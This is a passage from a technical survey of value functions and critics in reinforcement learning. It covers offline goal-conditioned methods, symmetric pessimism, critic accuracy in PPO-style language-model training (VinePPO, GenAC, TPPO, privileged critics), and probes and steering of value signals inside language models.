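To find the cause, they swapped the networks of two existing methods. GCIVL learns by bootstrapping and normally uses a plain network, which leaked. QRL, which did not leak, uses a different training objective and a network designed to output distances that obey the triangle inequality. GCIVL leaked much less with QRL's network, while QRL failed to learn sensible values with a plain network. QRL's architecture, not its training objective, had therefore prevented the leaking.

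That architecture has its own problems. It tended to make GCIVL worse at moving objects with a robot arm, and QRL as a whole almost never succeeded there. Kang and colleagues propose a looser design:

V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖

The learned networks φ and ψ map the state and the goal to points, and the value is minus the distance between them. Moving a state's point changes its value for every goal at once, whereas a plain network can assign any value to any pair of state and goal. Many goals across a wall are far away by the open route, so to fit their values the network has to place the two sides of the wall far apart. Using separate networks for states and goals allows the way there to be longer than the way back.

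The full method, LAVL, adds a penalty for large jumps in value between successive moments of a recording. Since no recording passes through a wall, this smooths values along real paths without blurring them across walls. When the agent was a simple moving point, the penalty raised success in the largest maze from 35% to 95%. LAVL also splits the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that chooses the movements toward them. The table gives average success rates in percent by maze size.

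| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL, plain network | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| HIQL, plain network and two-part policy | 87 | 51 | 21 |
| OTA, HIQL with a shorter value horizon | 89 | 78 | 68 |
| LAVL | 94 | 85 | 85 |

LAVL was best on 20 of 22 datasets, including those for the robot arm, although it succeeded only 11% of the time at arranging three cubes. The agents were tested in the same mazes their data came from, so the results cover new combinations of familiar places and don't show that the value function would work in a new maze.

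### Pessimism and symmetry

Recordings also show only what followed the action someone took, not what would have followed other actions. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, met this problem in automated planning. They trained networks on a teacher's optimal plans for small problems and tested them on larger ones. The Q-values were costs, so lower was better. The networks predicted the cost of the teacher's actions well, with average errors between 0.5 and 2.2, but gave every other action nearly the same cost, so the resulting policies chose almost at random. The researchers fixed this by requiring the cost of every other action to be at least 1 higher than the cost of the teacher's action. In a delivery task called Transport, this raised the problem size that one type of network could handle from 46 to 100, the largest tested.

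The fix resembles pessimism, which means deliberately giving low value estimates to unfamiliar actions. Offline methods need pessimism because the policy would otherwise choose actions that the network overrates. Some researchers advise keeping it mild, since too much seems to hurt generalization. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount.

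Their proof uses a small example. An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Stopping ends the episode with a reward of 1, while waiting in either of two ways, A or B, changes nothing and brings no reward. With a discount of 0.9, the correct values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every point. Now suppose the network trains on four starting points, with pessimistic values that lower some of the waiting actions by 1:

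| Starting point | Stop | Wait A | Wait B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45°, not in training | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

Stopping has the highest value at all four training points. But the values for B follow a wave around the circle, and a network that learns this wave puts its peak at 45°, between the two training points where B's value is highest. At 45°, B has a value of 1.11, so the agent waits forever. If the training values had instead lowered both waiting actions by 10 at all four points, there would be no wave to learn, and the agent would stop everywhere.

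Weltevrede and colleagues state two theorems about infinitely wide networks trained to copy pessimistic values. If the values respect the symmetry of the problem and the best action's value is far enough above the others, the policy will very probably be optimal in new, rotated situations, however pessimistic the values are. In some problems, a mildly pessimistic value function that breaks the symmetry will very probably fail where a far more pessimistic one that respects it succeeds.

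The proof of the first theorem assumes that a pessimistic value can't be larger in magnitude than the true one, but −9.1 is lower than 0.9 and about ten times its magnitude. The claim about unlimited pessimism, on which the second theorem also relies, therefore needs a further argument. The experiments do support the general conclusion. In them, a two-jointed arm trained at four angles had to reach a target from new ones.

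| Largest reduction in value | New angles, symmetric | New angles, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The numbers are average returns, and 1 is about the best possible. The row for a reduction of 1 is the most informative, because both versions scored 1.0 at the training angles. With a reduction of 10, the asymmetric version did badly even at the training angles. Symmetric pessimism improved generalization, because lowering the value of every action except the best one means that a larger error is needed to rank another action first. The resulting values are very inaccurate, but they still rank the best action first.

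Real recordings are rarely symmetric. When Weltevrede and colleagues trained the arm on mixed-quality recordings from a single angle, it scored 0.34 at new angles. Adding rotated copies of the recordings raised this to 0.68, and penalizing the policy for responding differently to the rotated copies raised it to 0.96. Both techniques require the designer to know the symmetry in advance, and the evidence comes from one simulated arm. Applying the techniques to the policy alone worked at least as well as applying them to the critic or to both, so it is unclear how much of the problem lies in the values.

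### Is value learning the bottleneck?

Researchers long blamed poor value functions for the failures of offline learning. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this in more than 15,000 training runs, separately varying the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy. It considered two other possible causes, that the method for turning values into a policy may make poor use of what the value function has learned, and that the policy may generalize poorly to states it encounters only when it acts.

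Both mattered, often more than the values did. A popular way to obtain a policy, AWR, imitates recorded actions with a weight of e^(αA), where A is the advantage and α sets how selective it is. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 2, so a few examples can dominate. The alternative, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's action to raise Q while staying close to the recorded actions. On a simulated walking task, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the score from 99 to 191. Keeping AWR but learning the values a different way changed the score only from 99 to 94. DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings.

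To study generalization, Park and colleagues let agents trained offline keep learning by acting, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents improved only in the states they visited themselves. Their errors in the recorded states hardly changed, which suggests that offline training had already reduced those errors about as far as it could.

They then tried correcting the policy while it acted, using the frozen Q-function:

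a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This moves the action a small step of size β in the direction that raises Q fastest. It improved performance in many tasks, often by a lot, so the Q-function must have contained useful information in situations where the policy was poor. At least for small adjustments, the value function was more robust than the policy.

The main exception was a large maze with sparse rewards and long recordings, where the method of learning values determined whether the agent succeeded at all. Later results suggest this exception was important. The 2025 study of long tasks by Park and colleagues used more flexible policies and 100 times as much data, which largely removed the obstacles found in 2024, but accumulated value errors still held the agents back. These errors were also easy to miss. In the combination-lock test, ordinary DQN's value errors grew with distance from the goal,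 but its errors against the training targets were about the same as those of the version that bootstrapped less often.

Kang and colleagues' maze results support the same conclusion. In one test, they kept HIQL's method of obtaining a policy and replaced only the value function that guides the choice of intermediate goals. The success rate on two maze datasets rose from almost zero to over 80%.

The policy still matters in long tasks. The 2025 study found that it was hard to succeed at all with eight cubes unless the policy was split into intermediate goals and movements, and that this split helped even an agent that learned only by imitation, without values. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) similarly describes obtaining the policy as often the key factor in final performance, but value learning as a key bottleneck in long and complex problems. The dispute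 is therefore now mostly about task length. In shorter tasks, improving the policy usually helps more than improving the values, while in long tasks with sparse rewards, even a good policy method can't make up for values that are wrong far from the goal.

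## Critics in the training of language models

A language model working on a math problem also faces a long task with a sparse reward, since it may write thousands of words before a program checks its answer. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting, so the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model finish the same partial answer a hundred times and counting the successes. This makes a language model's critic unusually easy to check, because nobody can return a real robot and the towel it is dropping to exactly the same state.

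### PPO and GRPO on the same eight answers

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Each round of training has four operations:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, and a checker gives each answer a score R.
2. The critic estimates the value of every partial answer along the way.
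3. PPO computes an advantage for each token, using the same weighted sum of errors as DAAC. With γ = λ = 1, most terms cancel and leave Âₜ = R − V(sₜ).
4. The policy trains on these advantages, and the critic trains to predict R from every partial answer.

For the policy's update, PPO tries to increase

min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12. This limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

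GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same problem and uses their average score as the baseline. Suppose a model writes eight answers and three are correct:

| Baseline | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 1 − 3/8 = +0.625 | 0 − 3/8 = −0.375 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation (0.484) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
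| Average of the other seven | 1 − 2/7 = +0.714 | 0 − 3/7 = −0.429 |

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The middle row is the original form of GRPO, which gives extra weight to problems where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The last row is a variant called RLOO, which differs from the first row only by a constant factor, here 7/8, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison point out in *LE CRITIQUE* (2026). If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

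One of the five wrong answers might have a sound first half. An accurate critic's estimate might start at 0.375, rise to 0.8 by the middle and fall to 0.05 after a false claim. PPO's advantages are then −0.375 for the first token, −0.8 for the false claim and −0.05 for what follows. GRPO gives −0.375 to every token, so in this answer it discourages the sound first half as much as the mistake. Over many answers, GRPO's average update is the same as PPO's, because other answers with the same sound beginning succeed, but PPO with an accurate critic needs fewer answers to estimate that average well.

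Training with a critic also takes more memory and computation. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 GB of memory during training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a round of GRPO, which has no critic, takes about 60% as much computation as a round of PPO. But GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, which slows training when some answers are very long.

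### Why critics fell out of use

PPO with a critic was the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences. After DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, open research largely moved to methods without critics. In 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI still considered critics hard to justify because simpler methods work so well. GRPO is the standard baseline for most new training methods. The leading closed labs publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they use critics.

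DeepSeek gave several reasons for avoiding learned judgments of single reasoning steps. Steps are hard to separate from one another and hard to label automatically as right or wrong, and a model may learn to exploit a network that rewards its steps. These objections apply more to a reward model for steps than to a value function, because rewarding steps changes the policy's objective, while using a value function as a baseline does not.

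DeepSeek's other doubt, which Patel put to Sutskever, does concern value functions. DeepSeek reasoned that models often revise their work during long reasoning, so an early mistake is weak evidence about the result. But a correct value already takes revisions into account. If a model recovers from a certain mistake nine times out of ten, the correct value after that mistake is 0.9. Revision makes values harder to learn, but not meaningless. Sutskever replied that doubting this shows a lack of faith in deep learning, which is a prediction that networks will learn the values anyway. Measurements of existing critics give that prediction little support so far, although some newer designs do better.

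### What a bad critic can and cannot change

A baseline that depends only on the state, as already shown, leaves the average policy update unchanged. The same holds for a baseline that uses extra information, as long as that information is independent of the current action. Let h be the prompt and everything written so far, y the next token, and z the extra information, such as the scores of other answers to the same problem. Once h is known, z and y are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

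E[b(h, z) · ∇log π(y|h) | h] = E[b(h, z) | h] · E[∇log π(y|h) | h]

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 and their changes cancel out.

Subtracting b from the observed score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, however inaccurate b is. The proof fails if z includes a later part of the same answer or the answer's score, because these depend on y.

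A bad baseline makes updates noisier, because their noise grows roughly with the average of (R − b)². If a model solves a problem half the time, this average is 0.25 with the correct baseline of 0.5 and at most 0.5 with any other baseline between 0 and 1, so even a useless critic at most doubles the number of answers required for an equally precise update. If the model solves the problem only 10% of the time, a critic that outputs 0.9 increases the average about eightfold, from 0.09 to 0.73. Training without a critic can therefore easily beat training with a bad one, even though both have the same objective.

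This protection depends on using the full observed score. With λ below 1, the critic's estimates replace part of it. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the final score has a direct weight of only 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035 in the advantage of a token written 200 tokens before the end. Almost all of the training signal then comes from the critic, and its errors can change what the policy learns. Venkatraman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's published comparison covered only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. On a set of reasoning puzzles, they tried λ = 0.999888, which preserves about 40% of the final score's weight across 8,192 tokens. It clearly beat λ = 1, so some reliance on the critic can help, even if too much is harmful.

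### How accurate the critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a math model with PPO and measured the true value of each reasoning step with 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. The share of correct estimates started low and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones.

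Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average score of nine continuations from each step. By the same standard, 70–90% of its estimates were correct. This average can only be a multiple of 1/9, and the multiples nearest to 0.5 are 0.44 and 0.56, so no estimate falls within the margin when the true value is 0.5. Most of the correct estimates must therefore come from steps after which the result was nearly certain.

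On a harder test, picking the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Most reasoning steps hardly change the probability of success, so near-ties make the result partly a matter of luck. Even so, using the nine continuations identified the best step much more reliably.

The critic nevertheless looked well trained by the usual standard, explained variance, which is

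1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

and reached 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can score this high by recognizing only how hard a problem is. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 throughout each answer has an explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81, yet cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

Better estimates made training faster. With VinePPO, a model with 1.1 billion parameters matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. Better estimates also improved generalization. At the same accuracy on training problems, the VinePPO models answered more test problems correctly. This is evidence that values affect more than the speed of learning, though the test problems came from the same datasets as the training problems. One possible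 reason is that noisy updates reward accidental features of successful answers, which a model can memorize but which don't help it solve new problems.

Another test checks only whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and saved it at five points. For each saved version, they took 512 answers and measured the value at nine places in each by running 128 continuations from every place. Between neighbouring places, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value in 50.34% of cases at the first save and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model wrote incorrectly that an equation had only one solution, and the measured value dropped by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

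Even a perfect critic would not score 100% on this test. With 128 continuations, the measured difference can have a standard error of about 0.06, so the measurement sometimes gives the wrong sign for small changes. But noise is not the main reason for the poor result. In a separate experiment with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic was right about 51% of the time even when the researchers counted only changes larger than one standard error.

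Critics also have trouble with agents that act in several steps. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *FROM OUTCOMES TO STEPS*, tested critics on simulated household chores and online shopping. They sampled several actions from the same situation, continued the task several times after each one, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task and was close to chance in the farthest third of situations. Accuracy improved overall during training, but with setbacks, and the critic's training error fell and then rose again.

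These results seem to conflict with those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found that the critic's error grew toward the end of an answer. They suspect that the critic memorized familiar openings and failed on the more varied later steps, much as critics in Procgen memorized levels. The two teams also measured different things, error in Kazemnejad's case and the ranking of actions in the other. Late in a math answer, most true values are close to 0 or 1, so a critic whose estimates stay near 0.5 makes large errors. Far from the end of a household task, the available actions may differ little in value, so a critic with a small error can still rank them almost at random.

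### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary critics do too little computation. A critic reads a partial answer and estimates its value after a fixed number of network layers, but judging whether a proof will succeed may take many steps in sequence. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, some value functions can't be computed by any network of fixed depth and reasonable width. The experiments are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and results varied sharply between training runs.

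Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that first writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which becomes a value between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes the size of the model it is judging and that model's recent success rate, because a value depends on the policy. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, itself a poor forecaster of the model's success, and then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

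1 − (R − V)²

This rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and a forecast of 0.5 earns 0.75.

GenAC had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size, and larger versions did better. It was also better at picking the best of several next segments of an answer:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
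| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The policy improved less than the critic did. On six math tests, models trained with GenAC averaged 51.90%, compared with 50.22% for GRPO and 50.39% for PPO with an ordinary critic given extra training beforehand. After two more runs of each baseline, the averages were 49.96% for GRPO and 50.85% for PPO with the ordinary critic, whose best run reached 51.23%. GenAC had only one run, so its lead over PPO with an ordinary critic is uncertain. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but GenAC used about 4.5 times as much total computation as GRPO.

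Shan and colleagues then tested both critics on unfamiliar problems. The table gives the average squared error on each dataset, in the researchers' order of increasing distribution shift. DeepScaleR is the training set, and GPQA consists of science questions.

| Dataset (shift) | GenAC | Ordinary critic | GenAC's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (none) | 0.0531 | 0.0666 | 20% |
| MATH500 (mild) | 0.0796 | 0.1311 | 39% |
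| AIME24 (moderate) | 0.0249 | 0.0524 | 52% |
| GPQA (high) | 0.0300 | 0.0583 | 49% |

GenAC's advantage is larger on all the unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one, but neither critic's error rises steadily with the shift. Both did worst on MATH500, where the shift is mild, and both had smaller errors on AIME24 and GPQA than on their training data.

The likely reason is that the true values vary more in some datasets than in others. Wang and colleagues found that the same base model solves 8.2% of AIME24 problems and 54.3% of MATH500 problems. If the average value is p, a critic that always predicts p has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.075 for AIME24 and 0.25 for MATH500. A critic can therefore have a small error on AIME24 just by always predicting a low chance of success. The ordinary critic's error of 0.0524 on AIME24 may be hardly better than that of a constant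 prediction, while its 0.1311 on MATH500 could be a substantial improvement. The measured values are also noisy because each comes from only 16 continuations. This noise raises the squared error by as much as 0.016 when success and failure are equally likely, and by almost nothing when failure is nearly certain.

The table doesn't include the error of a constant guess for each dataset, so it can't show how robust either critic is. It does show that GenAC keeps its lead over the other critic on new problems, which it would not do if it had only memorized its training set.

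### Adding up the evidence for success

TPPO changes what the critic outputs. As a model writes, each token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed, and Bayes' rule describes how the probability should change. If V is the current value, the odds of success are V/(1 − V). Each new token multiplies them by

P(token | the answer will succeed) / P(token | the answer will fail)

In the example with eight answers, the odds start at 3 to 5, or 0.6. A step that is three times as common in successful answers raises them to 1.8, which corresponds to a value of 0.64. A mistake that is ten times as common in failed answers then lowers them to 0.18, or a value of 0.15.

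Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. Like an ordinary critic, it trains only on the final scores, but it uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. The individual numbers need not match the true evidence, because the loss depends only on the probabilities computed from their sums.

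On seven math tests, TPPO raised the average from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its gains over GRPO were slightly smaller, at 6.2 and 7.4 points. On three general reasoning tests, which differ greatly from the math problems used in training, TPPO beat PPO by 4.1 and 2.1 points.

These gains are large for a critic that still often gets the direction wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained critics for the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. That two-point difference hardly seems enough to explain the eight-point gain in math.

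With λ = 1, however, the direction matters less than it appears to. The advantage is R − V, so its accuracy at each token depends on how close V is to the true value. A critic can estimate that value about right while missing most of its small rises and falls. On answers to competition problems, TPPO's estimates were closer to the measured values than PPO's at every position.

Wang and colleagues also report that, after the first save, TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Most of this improvement probably comes from differences between the two models' answers, not from a better critic. R is either 0 or 1 and TPPO's estimates lie in between, so R − V automatically has the right sign unless the correct advantage is exactly zero. The correct advantage is zero when all 128 continuations end the same way as the original answer, and the test then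 counts practically any estimate as a miss. Such cases were more common in the PPO model's answers. At the last save, the measured value changed between neighbouring places in 49% of cases for PPO and 68% for TPPO. This 19-point gap is the same size as the gap in sign accuracy, and the two gaps are within two points of each other at all five saves.

Less noise is a more convincing explanation. By the baseline proof, a better critic helps mainly by reducing noise when λ = 1. TPPO's policy updates were smaller, and its model kept more variety in its answers for longer. A model that settles too early on one way of answering stops finding better ones, so noise early in training can have lasting effects even if it averages out in each update. The loss function also contributed. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy beat PPO but not TPPO, while TPPO with squared error deteriorated early. The experiments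 used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains hold for much larger ones.

### Critics for agents

Liu and colleagues' remedy for agents, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed. Actions that raise this prediction get extra credit, weighted by how reliable recent predictions have been. If 40% of recent attempts succeeded, always predicting 0.4 would give a mean squared error of 0.24. A critic with half that error, 0.12, gets an accuracy score of 0.5. SCALE multiplies this score by the explained variance. If that is also 0.5, the extra credit is reduced to a quarter of its full weight.

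SCALE beat the best competing method by up to 4.1 points. In a test of tool use, it scored 51.75% and PPO scored 36.25%. SCALE scored 48.00% without the reliability weighting and 43.25% without the success output. That last version should be close to plain PPO, but it scored 7 points higher, so part of SCALE's gain must come from something else. It may come from giving credit to whole actions instead of single tokens.

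*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept only the first 2 of a critic's 28 layers. In the household and shopping tasks, agents trained with this smaller critic succeeded more often than those trained with the full one, and the critic's computing time fell by about 90%. This complicates the theory behind GenAC, because removing most of the layers should have hurt performance if critics mainly lacked computation. But Shan and colleagues had also found that ordinary critics gain little from size, so both results suggest that such critics use their layers poorly. Written reasoning may help because it is a different kind of computation, closer to what language models learn in their original training.

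Researchers can also improve a critic by choosing better data for it. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) runs extra continuations from the points in a task where the new data should reduce the critic's error the most. These are mostly points where the critic's estimate differs from the results so far or where the outcome is still uncertain. With the same budget for generated text, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.4% on a web research test, compared with 48.2% for GRPO, the strongest alternative. On legal reasoning it scored 56.5%, compared with 52.4%. The main comparison did not include PPO with an ordinary critic, so it doesn't separate the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of choosing the continuations well.

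### Critics that see the answer

The baseline proof still holds when the critic uses information that the policy never sees. Venkatraman and colleagues apply this to language models by showing the critic the correct answer, or other answers to the same problem together with their scores. In a Sudoku task, the model fills in one cell at a time while the critic sees the completed grid. This critic can judge a move by comparing it with the grid, whereas an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle. The critic must not see the rest of the answer it is judging, because the proof would then fail.

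In all four experiments, models trained with such a privileged critic earned more reward than those trained with an ordinary one. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic had done worse than GRPO's group average. In a task about predicting what a program does, the critic was given only three other answers and their scores, but it still outperformed both the ordinary critic and the group average. All the models had 4 billion parameters, and the comparison with the group average did not include the critic's extra computation.

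The same team's other method, TETHER, protects training from a bad critic by mixing its estimate with the average score of the other answers:

b = (1 − w) · (average of the others) + w · V

The weight w starts at 0 and changes according to which mixture best predicted the scores in earlier batches. For one of the five wrong answers in the example, the other answers' scores average 3/7 = 0.43. If the critic predicts 0.8 and w is 0.25, the baseline is 0.52. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

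A privileged critic that needs the correct answer works only on problems that someone has already solved. It can help train a model that later does well on new problems, but it can't be used to check whether that model's approach is working halfway through an unsolved problem.

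## Value signals inside language models

Many language models now train without a critic, but such a model might still represent how well its answer is going. It first learned to write by predicting human text. Recognizing when a solution has gone wrong would help it predict what comes next, because such a solution usually continues differently from one that is on course.

A mathematical link between policies and values gives another reason to look, as Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou point out in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). In an idealized setting, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets how random its choices are. Then

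log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where V is a "soft" value that also gives credit for varied choices. But this equation fixes only the difference between Q and V. Q-values of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same policy as 0.5 and 0.1, although the second situation is worse. A model could therefore choose every word well without representing value, so only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Training a probe

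Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small network that researchers train to estimate some quantity from these activations without changing the language model.

The probe that Xu and colleagues trained has two layers. It takes the activations from one layer of the model and outputs a value. It learns by bootstrapping, which here means reducing the squares of

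δₜ = γ·V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) for each token, and δ = R − V(s_T) at the end of the answer

where R is the answer's score, 1 or 0, and γ is 0.99999.

In their main test, Xu and colleagues read the probe's output right after the question, before the model had written anything. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then removed the probe's inputs, or units, with the smallest weights. The AUC hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the units remained, or fewer than about 36 in a layer of 3,584. This held for several model families and for math, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

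The chance of success is a single number, so one unit could in principle represent it, which makes the small number of units less surprising. The accuracy was also modest. Over four models and two benchmarks, the AUC averaged 0.67 when Xu and colleagues used the best number of units in each case, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the units and 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

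Before the answer begins, a probe can only detect which questions are hard for the model. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8, but there it only has to classify a finished solution as right or wrong. Neither test covers Sutskever's case, in which a model detects partway through a solution that its approach won't work.

### The same units across tasks and models

If these units are a property of the model and not just of one dataset, probes trained on different data should identify the same ones. Xu and colleagues compared the units identified using two math datasets and one science dataset. The overlap was greater than expected by chance and rose sharply for the most important units.

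They also compared a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with two models that other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. For the top 1% of units, the overlap was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. Two sets of 36 units with an overlap of 0.28 share about 16 units. The base model therefore contained much of this information before any reinforcement learning, with or without a critic.

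Overlap shows only where the information is. Two probes can rely on the same 16 units but combine them in opposite ways, in which case a probe trained on one task would fail on the other. Xu and colleagues tested transfer for one pair of datasets by applying a probe trained on competition math (MATH500) to school math (GSM8K). It reached an AUC of 0.69, slightly better than the 0.66 for question length.

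### Units that track changes in expected success

The middle of an answer needs a different test. Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each partial answer several times to estimate its value. The change from one paragraph to the next,

δₜ = γ·V̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁)

is positive when a paragraph makes success more likely than before. They trained a second probe to predict this change from the average activations in the paragraph, and again found that a small share of units was enough. They named these "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal whether a reward was better or worse than expected.

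In the published examples, the activation of one unit, number 1,517 in the fifth layer, peaks when the model finds a key step and drops when it makes a mistake. But Xu and colleagues selected these examples, and the average result is weaker. Even when they counted only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). With a threshold of 0.1, the average was 0.15. Individual layers may do better.

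The signal still seems to have some practical use. Xu and colleagues had a model write four continuations at the end of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% with random choice. The comparison is probably noisy, because taking the most common of several answers, which usually helps, did much worse than random choice for one model (64.8% against 77.3%).

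### What happens when the value units go silent

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. For example, activations reflect the length of the question, and a probe could predict success from length even if the model never uses it. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

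Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value units to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH500, where the intact model scored 75.2%. The next-token units come from a probe that predicts the next word instead of success. Wanda ranks units using both their weights and activations.

| Layer | Value units | Random units | Next-token units | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
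| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

These units matter for solving math problems. To check whether the damage was specific to reasoning, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on questions that only require recalling a fact. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. They ran this check only in layer 2, where math accuracy dropped much less than in the other layers, so it doesn't show that recall would stay accurate in layer 5, where math accuracy collapsed.

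Even in layer 2, the contrast may have a simpler explanation. Suppose silencing the units adds a 2.3% risk of error to every step of any task. A 30-step solution would then be free of errors only half the time (0.977³⁰ = 0.50), which is roughly the drop in math accuracy, while a one-step factual answer would be almost unaffected. General damage can therefore look like damage to reasoning, or to a sense of progress, because reasoning takes more steps.

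Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and name two other concerns. Probes trained on different samples of answers might select different units, and the selected units might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Silencing a large activation disturbs every later layer, whatever the unit represents. In layer 2, silencing several kinds of units already known for their extreme activations or weights lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, less than silencing the selected units did. This makes overlap less likely to explain the whole effect, but doesn't rule it out.

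### Turning confidence up and down

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. Unlike silencing, steering should have the opposite effect on behaviour when the direction is reversed, a pattern that general damage can't easily explain.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that represents value. They used 300 written conversations in which a model must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only with +1 or −1. At some point the model discovers the rule. In the next paragraph the model writes, they averaged the activations after the words that satisfy the rule and subtracted the average from before those words. They call the difference, v, the value axis. It separated "before" from "after" with an AUC above 0.95 for rules not used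 to construct it. However, "after" always comes later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly represent position.

The results on other tasks are more informative. Activations along the axis were higher when the model later called its answer to a competition math problem correct, and dropped just before it went back to correct itself. Jiang and colleagues then steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations:

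h ← h + α·v

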